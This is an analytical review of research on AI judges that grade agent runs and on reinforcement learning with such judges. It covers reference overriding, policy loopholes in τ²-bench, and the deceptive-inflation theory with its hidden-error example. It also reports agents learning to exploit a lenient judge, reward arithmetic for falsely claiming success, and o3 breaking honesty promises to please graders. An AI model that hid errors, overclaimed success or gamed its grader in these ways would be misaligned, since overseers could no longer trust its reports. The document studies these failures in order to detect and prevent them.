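A judge may override a reference even when told to follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with factual questions. A judge normally receives the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. The researchers replaced the reference with a wrong one. In the harshest version, they used a random answer of the same type from another question, so the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan.

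With the swapped reference, a candidate that names Bing Russell should pass and one that names Shere Khan should fail. The table shows what six of the 13 judges did on 1,000 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries:

| Judge | Accepted when the answer matched the swapped reference (should be 100%) | Accepted when the answer was true but contradicted it (should be 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 8% |
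| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 51% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 98% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 7% |

With the true references, all six judges accepted at least 94% of matching answers. GPT-4o could therefore match answers to references, but it rejected nearly three quarters of the answers that agreed with a wrong reference that conflicted with its own knowledge. Judges can also wrongly accept answers. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 77% of the answers that contradicted the swapped reference.

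Lee and colleagues attribute this to the judges' own knowledge, and a further test supports this explanation. When the swapped reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, the judge lost almost no accuracy. The judges also followed the reference more closely on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge was presumably weaker.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy on any of the four datasets, and reasoning removed most of the loss for Qwen3-30B. The paper therefore goes too far when it says that all the judges show substantial drops and that greater capacity doesn't help. Changing the prompt helped less than using a better model. GPT-4o's accuracy on NQ-Open fell by 37 points when the reference was swapped at random. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 23 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.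 In its reasoning, GPT-4o often wrote that the reference was incorrect and gave the right answer instead.

The judge was asked to apply the reference and didn't, but whether that counts as a failure depends on what the reference is for. Some real answer keys are wrong, including several in the original τ-bench, and a judge that detects such errors can be more accurate than one that always follows the key.

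This study also covers only single answers. The problem may be smaller for agent runs, because a judge has no reason to expect a simulated customer's refund to be $686 rather than $412. It is more likely to matter when the reference clashes with common sense, as when an airline's rule forbids a change most airlines would allow. Overriding also probably doesn't explain the regression-test result, since a judge has little reason to doubt a real bug fix.

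### Success criteria written before the run

Instead of a full solution, a developer can give the judge a short description of what success looks like. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) does this in a pipeline that produces training examples for web agents. A model explores a website, then writes a task and a hint about the expected outcome, for example that a code repository should contain a new file with a certain name. The agent receives only the task, while the judge also receives the run and the hint. The pipeline uses Gemini 3 Pro at every stage.

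This differs from the Universal Verifier's rubric, which a model writes from the task alone. A model that has explored the site can name products, users and pages that exist there. The instruction "change the delivery address" may not be enough for a judge to work out which page would confirm the change, and the hint can identify that page.

When Lù and Reddy had the judge assess the runs again without the hints, its verdict changed for 632 of 2,968 runs (21%). They report that 144 runs went from success to failure, and call these false positives that the hints had helped to catch. These claims contradict each other, because a false positive that the hints had caught would go from failure to success without them. If the 144 runs did go from success to failure, the other 488 went from failure to success and the hints made the judge stricter overall, but if the paper reversed the direction,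 the hints made it more lenient.

The experiment also does not establish that the changed verdicts were more accurate, since the researchers never compared the judge with human labels. Their evidence is indirect: a small model trained on 600 runs that the judge approved when given hints completed 37.8% of 381 WebArena tasks, against 35.4% for one trained on runs approved without hints. That difference of nine tasks could be due to chance.

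### One changed requirement

Success criteria matter most when two runs look equally complete and differ in one requirement. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such cases. People wrote pairs of closely related instructions for desktop software and recorded themselves carrying out both. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other. After review, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps.

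In one mismatched case, the instruction specifies a logo with a triangular accent, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it, combining it with the rest of the design and exporting the file without a mistake. The work looks finished and is wrong only because it doesn't match the instruction.

The researchers removed parts of the view from one judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, to find out what it needed. The percentages below follow from their counts for about 520 cases:

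| What the judge saw | Successes accepted | Mismatched runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and actions, no instruction | 98% | 100% |
| Actions only, no instruction | 99% | over 99% |
| Final screenshot only, no instruction | 86% | 90% |
| Instruction and actions | 82% | 66% |
| Instruction and final screenshot | 41% | 43% |

Without the instruction, the judge accepted 98.9% of the full runs by the paper's count, including all 273 mismatched ones. It could not have told matched and mismatched runs apart, because the same recording can appear in both groups. It could have rejected them all, but this judge, at least, treats a tidy run as a success when no requirement is stated.

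The last row of the table shows that the instruction is not enough either. With the instruction and only the final screenshot, the judge became much stricter but accepted slightly more mismatched runs than successes. A requirement defines what the judge should look for, but in these long tasks the evidence was usually on an earlier screen.

The instruction in AgentHorizon is the ordinary task text that nearly every judge receives, not a hidden specification. Still, the result suggests that a judge not shown a company's policy will probably pass a tidy run that breaks it, as happened with most of the forbidden changes in Im's test.

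Stronger judges given the whole instruction and the whole run still misjudged many of the 528 more difficult cases. GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent that could open any screenshot, rejected 90% of the mismatched runs and accepted 72% of the successes. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 75% and accepted 77%. In one run that Opus passed, the person had also posted an update to an all-staff channel, which the instruction had not asked for. These judges had access to the deciding fact and the requirement it violated, but either never opened the right screenshot or gave it too little weight. Lù and colleagues chose the difficult cases by how often three other models got them wrong, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary runs. On the 683 easier cases, both judges had a balanced accuracy above 92%.

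### A valid solution the reference leaves out

Like a fixed check, a reference can cause a judge to deny credit to a run that succeeds in a way the reference's author did not foresee. Anthropic reported an example in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. In an airline task from τ²-bench, a customer wants to change a Basic Economy flight. The airline's policy forbids this, so the expected answer is a refusal. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*, the model noticed that the policy lets any passenger, including those in Basic Economy, upgrade to another cabin. It proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight under the new fare's rules.

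The benchmark scored this as a failure because the database should be unchanged after a refusal, and the upgrade and new flight changed it. A judge that treated the expected end state as the standard would also have to fail the run, while a judge with only the policy could check the upgrade and the new flight separately and find that both were allowed.

Whether the solution was valid is debatable. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes the model card, in which Anthropic calls the behaviour loophole exploitation and reports that it disappeared when the policy stated that the airline wanted to prevent any route to a change. The agent followed the policy as written, but the benchmark's designers had apparently meant something stricter. Neither a judge nor a person can tell from the run whether the airline would have been happy to sell the upgrade. If it would have been, the agent was denied credit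 for good service; if not, the reference was right and the policy was badly worded.

The sealed outcome in the regression-test experiment has a similar weakness. If a bug report doesn't specify how the program should behave, an agent may write a sensible test for behaviour that the maintainers did not choose. The test then fails with the real fix and counts as a bad test.

One remedy is to tell the judge that a run can be correct even if it differs from the reference, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* does for software fixes. This makes judging harder, because a clever solution and a forbidden one can differ from the reference in the same way. In Im's airline runs, the upgraded ticket and the forbidden cancellations all changed a database that should have stayed unchanged. A judge that excuses such changes too readily will pass the cancellations. The policy can help the judge tell clever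 changes from forbidden ones, but in Im's test it also led GPT-5.6 Sol to reject most of the correct runs.

Another remedy is to use the reference to judge the clear cases and have a person review the runs that depart from it, as Gan and colleagues did for WebArena-Lite. More failures mean more runs to review, and the review misses bad runs that happen to match the reference.

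## Training an agent on a judge with a partial view

When a judge wrongly passes a run in a benchmark, the score is wrong but the agent doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict is used as a reward, so training makes the behavior that earned it more likely. The agent can therefore learn to produce the kinds of runs that the judge passes by mistake.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. Human evaluators watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to these choices, and the robot trained on that function. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, where it "only appeared to be grasping it". The evaluators couldn't judge depth well enough from the video to tell a real grasp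 from a fake one. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

### What training maximises

Lang and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a mathematical model. The environment passes through a sequence of states s, and each state carries a reward. The sum of these rewards is the true return, G(s). The evaluator sees only observations, O(s), and forms a belief B about which sequence produced them. To the evaluator, the run is therefore worth the average return of everything that might have happened:

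G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all possible sequences s′

An agent's true performance, J, is the average of G over its runs, and its apparent performance, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. In the model, the evaluator compares two runs and usually prefers the one that looks better. A standard learning algorithm assumes that these choices reflect which run is really better. If it has unlimited comparisons and the state fully determines the observations, it trains the agent to maximise J_obs instead of J.

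For each run, the *overestimation error* E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* E⁻ is the shortfall in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two ways in which an agent can go wrong compared with a reference agent:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the agent more than the reference, and its runs look better.
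- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the agent less than the reference, but it really does worse. It has paid too much to make its good work visible.

Their theorem compares an agent that is optimal for J_obs but not for J with one that is optimal for J but not for J_obs. If observations contain no randomness, the first agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any agent,

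J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The first agent looks better than the second but does worse, so the left side is larger for the first agent. Therefore, either its average E⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation) or its average E⁻ is lower (overjustification).

The theorem doesn't imply that a partial view always does harm, because the behaviour that looks best to the judge can also be the best. The theorem also applies only to optimal agents, and real training produces agents that are well short of optimal.

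### The price of a hidden error

In the paper's example, an agent that installs graphics software can benefit from hiding errors. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit, which is worth 10 points if it works and −5 if it fails. Hiding the error message from a failed installation loses the agent a further point, because the user dislikes errors being hidden.

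Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator assigns equal probability to the agent having stopped after the drivers (worth 1) and having hidden a failure (worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5). The evaluator's expected value for the run is therefore −2.

| After installing the drivers, the agent … | True average (J) | How it looks (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
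| installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator, although it is worse than logging them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points. The evaluator in this example is already quite suspicious, but with these rewards, logging errors looks better only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator, the agents switched behaviour at the threshold the theory predicts.

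An evaluator that is too suspicious can teach the agent to take bad actions just to leave an entry in the log. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a missing log entry hides a failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the evaluator scores stopping at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the result is worth −2.5, and the evaluator scores it at −2.5 too. So the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

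Lang and colleagues tested whether training could correct for the evaluator's limited view by using a learner that knew exactly what the evaluator believed. It found the best behaviour in three of four settings where standard training had not, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. It failed in the 50–50 case in the table because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so the learner couldn't work out the value of each behaviour from the evaluator's choices.

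### From human evaluators to AI judges

The model concerns people, but the proof needs only an evaluator whose score depends on what it sees. For an AI judge, let G be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and replace G_obs with the chance that the judge passes the run. The average errors then become familiar quantities:

pass rate = success rate + share of runs given false credit − share of runs wrongly rejected

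If a trained agent passes the judge more often than the best agent but actually succeeds less often, the judge must be wrongly passing more of its runs or wrongly rejecting fewer of them. The theorem applies equally to missing and underweighted evidence. A judge that fails to notice that the agent never made a refund call counts as an evaluator with a mistaken belief.

The model assumes that observations depend on the environment and not directly on what the agent says about it, which suits AI agents badly. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing, but they leave this case out of their analysis. An agent's closing message is the same kind of evidence. One can formally count the message as part of the state, but then the agent can create favourable evidence just by writing it, which is much easier than making a log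 look clean.

AI judges may also be slower than people to learn that an agent makes false claims. An evaluator who knew how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would know what a silent log usually meant, so J_obs would equal J. A person who keeps finding false claims may grow suspicious, but a judge with fixed weights and a fixed prompt evaluates the thousandth false claim the same way as the first.

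### What a false claim earns

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks and knows when it has failed. Its judge accepts 90% of runs that claim success and none that admit failure. An agent that reports honestly claims success on 60% of tasks, and one that overclaims does so on all of them:

honest: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

always claiming: 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.90

The overclaiming agent earns two thirds more reward without completing any more tasks, and 40% of its accepted runs are failures.

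Now give the agent a better judge, which still accepts 90% of true claims but only 20% of false ones. Honest reporting still earns 0.54. Always claiming earns

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

and about 13% of the accepted runs are false (0.08 / 0.62). The gain from overclaiming has dropped from 0.36 to 0.08, but it hasn't disappeared. On a failed task, a false claim earns 0.2 on average and an admission earns nothing.

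When the agent is weaker, failures make up a larger share of the runs that the same judge accepts. If the agent succeeds on only 20% of tasks, true claims contribute 0.18 to the average reward and false claims contribute 0.16, so nearly half of the accepted runs are failures. Success rates of 20% to 30% are common in the experiments below.

Rewarding an agent for admitting failure could remove the incentive to claim success falsely. Let t be the chance that the judge accepts a true claim of success, f the chance that it accepts a false one, and h the reward for admitting failure, where an accepted claim earns 1. An agent that knows it has failed earns more on average by admitting it if h is greater than f, and succeeding still earns more than admitting failure if h is less than t. With t = 0.9, f = 0.2 and h = 0.25, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would average 0.64 by reporting honestly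 and 0.62 by always claiming success. But an agent unsure of its result would still gain by claiming success whenever it thought its chance of having succeeded was above 7%. For admitting failure to earn more whenever failure was more likely than success, h would have to be 0.55.

This remedy needs a judge that can tell true claims from false ones. If the judge sees only the closing message, and the agent words its true and false claims alike, then f equals t, and h cannot be both above f and below t. Either a false claim earns more than giving up, or success earns no more than giving up. The only solution is to show the judge more than the closing message.

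The three training experiments below all use a method called GRPO, which can amplify rare mistakes by the judge. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method scores each attempt against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but the judge passes one of them. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the wrongly passed attempt gets an advantage of +2.6 and the others get −0.4. Training then makes every step of that attempt more likely. If the judge had rejected all eight, their rewards would have been equal and the agent would have learned nothing from the task.

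### Hiding the agent's replies from the judge

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained computer-use agents entirely on an AI judge's verdicts. They withheld the agent's replies from the judge because the replies "may contain hallucinations of success". The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, saw the task and all the screenshots. It judged each run four times, and the agent received a reward only if all four verdicts were "success".

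To test these choices, the researchers labelled a sample of runs by hand and measured the judge's precision and recall. They then trained a separate agent with each version of the judge. The agent was UI-TARS-7B-DPO, and the test tasks involved the browser Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the video player VLC.

| What the judge saw | Precision | Recall | Failures passed, per 100 real successes | Trained agent's success |
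|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and the agent's replies | 44.3% | 74.5% | 94 | 24.0% |
| Screenshots only | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53 | 25.6% |
| Screenshots only, four unanimous verdicts | 61.5% | 51.1% | 32 | 27.2% |

When the judge saw the agent's replies, it passed more failed runs than successful ones. Removing the replies cut the wrong passes from 94 to 53 and the correct ones only from about 75 to 62. So this judge did better without the replies, although Sun and colleagues found that removing agents' thoughts slightly lowered accuracy on OSReward.

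The effect on the trained agent is less certain. Its success rate rose by 1.6 points when the judge no longer saw the replies, and by another 1.6 with unanimous voting, but these comparisons have no error bars. Yang and colleagues repeated their evaluations on the full OSWorld benchmark, where the scores of UI-TARS agents typically varied by about a point between evaluations. The subset used here is smaller, so its scores may vary more. Still, the agent improved each time the judge credited fewer failed runs, even though the judge also rejected more successful ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives harm training more than false negatives do.

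### Four rewards for a phone agent

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* compares a judge's accuracy with the success of the agent trained on its rewards. The researchers trained UI-TARS-7B-SFT on 553 easy phone tasks from AndroidWorld. The rewards came from either the benchmark's state checks or one of three AI judges. The judges saw up to 48 screenshots and the agent's actions, but not its reasoning. The researchers then used the state checks to measure each agent's success.

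The middle columns below are derived from the published precision and recall on 205 AndroidWorld runs (78 successes and 127 failures). The last two columns give each agent's best score during training.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Failures passed (of 127) | Successes rejected (of 78) | Agent's success, easy tasks | Agent's success, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State checks | 94.6% | 1 | 10 | 54.6% | 36.8% |
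| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 11 | 5 | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 4 | 19 | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 18 | 5 | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Agents performed better when the source of their reward was more accurate. This gives some support to choosing a judge by its benchmark score, but the evidence is weak. A random ordering of the four agents would match this ranking, which includes a tie, one time in twelve. Each agent also seems to have been trained only once, since the three random seeds apply to the evaluation. The agent trained on state checks had an advantage because the same checks provided its final score.

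GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.2 passed far fewer failed runs, and the agent trained on its verdicts did slightly better, which fits Yang and colleagues' conclusion. The researchers call this result only suggestive, because the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The GPT-5-mini result goes against the conclusion, because that judge passed more failed runs than GPT-5.2 but rejected far fewer successful ones, and its agent did better. Perhaps passing failed runs does the most harm when it happens as often as in *ZeroGUI*, and rejecting successful runs starts to matter as much once few failures are passed.

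### A judge that beat the rules

Wan and colleagues replaced OSWorld's rule-based reward with SeekJudge, their judge that queries one screenshot at a time. They trained two models separately on tasks in Chrome, the slide program Impress and the operating system itself, with 12 to 24 tasks in each area. They also tried rewards from CUAJudge and from OS-Themis, a judge that divides the work among several model calls. They tested the agents on tasks not used in training and scored them with OSWorld's rules.

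| Source of reward | Test success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test success, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge beat the rule-trained agents by an average of 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15. They scored higher in five of the six combinations of model and area. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B on operating-system tasks, where the SeekJudge agent scored 24.2% and the rule-trained agent 26.7%. The rule-trained agents scored higher on the training tasks, so they may have overfit to those few tasks.

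Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 runs labelled by OSWorld's rules, which SeekJudge replaced, to calibrate how it combines its ratings into a reward. They retrained only one agent without that calibration, and it scored 36.5% on Impress instead of 38.8%, still well above the 30.4% from training on the rules. SeekJudge also gives partial credit, while the rules only pass or fail a run. But training with a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge reached 35.9% on the same tasks, so partial credit doesn't explain the whole advantage.

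Wan and colleagues also recorded two verdicts on every training run of Qwen3-VL-8B, one from the judge that supplied the reward and one from OSWorld's rules. If the agent is really improving, both pass rates should rise.

| Source of reward | Rise in pass rate according to that source | Rise according to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 points | 16.0 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points |
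| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |

According to CUAJudge, the agent trained on it improved greatly, but the rules confirmed only a sixth of the gain. The agent probably learned to produce failures that CUAJudge accepts. Some of the other 25 points may be valid successes that the rules missed, but such misses would explain the gap only if they had become much more common during training.

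Testing CUAJudge on the untrained agent would not have revealed this. At the start of training, it passed 7.4 percentage points fewer runs than the rules did, but by the end it passed 17.7 points more. A judge can look strict on ordinary runs and still have weaknesses that an agent finds when rewarded for finding them. SeekJudge passed 8.2 points more runs than the rules at the start, and this gap grew only to 12.4 points.

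### Did the agents learn to overclaim?

The three training studies measured false credit and its effect on the agents' success, but none counted how often agents claimed success in failed runs before and after training. The extra runs that CUAJudge passed may have ended in false claims, or they may have left the task half finished but looking complete on the screen.

SeekJudge's reward includes a small penalty for falsely claiming completion. The penalty is 0.3 divided by the number of steps, or 0.02 in a 15-step run, while the main score seems to range from 0 to 1. Wan and colleagues tested the penalty only together with the rest of their step ratings, so its separate effect is unknown.

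*ZeroGUI* comes closest to measuring overclaiming. OSWorld's 369 tasks include 30 impossible ones, on which the agent should declare failure. The published averages imply that UI-TARS did so about 90% of the time before training and 70% afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that false rewards may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible task. Some of the change may also be a side effect of real progress, since an agent that gives up less often will complete more of the possible tasks. UI-TARS's success rate on those rose from 11.3% to 15.8%.

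Training can counteract this. Yang and colleagues deliberately included impossible tasks in the training set, so the agent could earn a reward by admitting failure. On the Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC tasks, the agent handled 41% of the impossible ones correctly, compared with 22% for an agent trained without impossible tasks.

Training may also make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and found that later versions sided more with the grader. A late version broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time if taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if taught that it rewarded honesty. The rates for an earlier version were 40% and 24%.

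*ZeroGUI*'s judge passed more failed runs when it saw the agent's replies, and training an agent on CUAJudge raised the judge's pass rate far more than the agent's real success rate. But it is still mostly a prediction that agents respond to such training by making more false claims, and that giving the judge a fuller view would stop them. A direct test would train the same agent twice, with judges that differ only in whether they can see the final state, and count the false claims in the failed runs.
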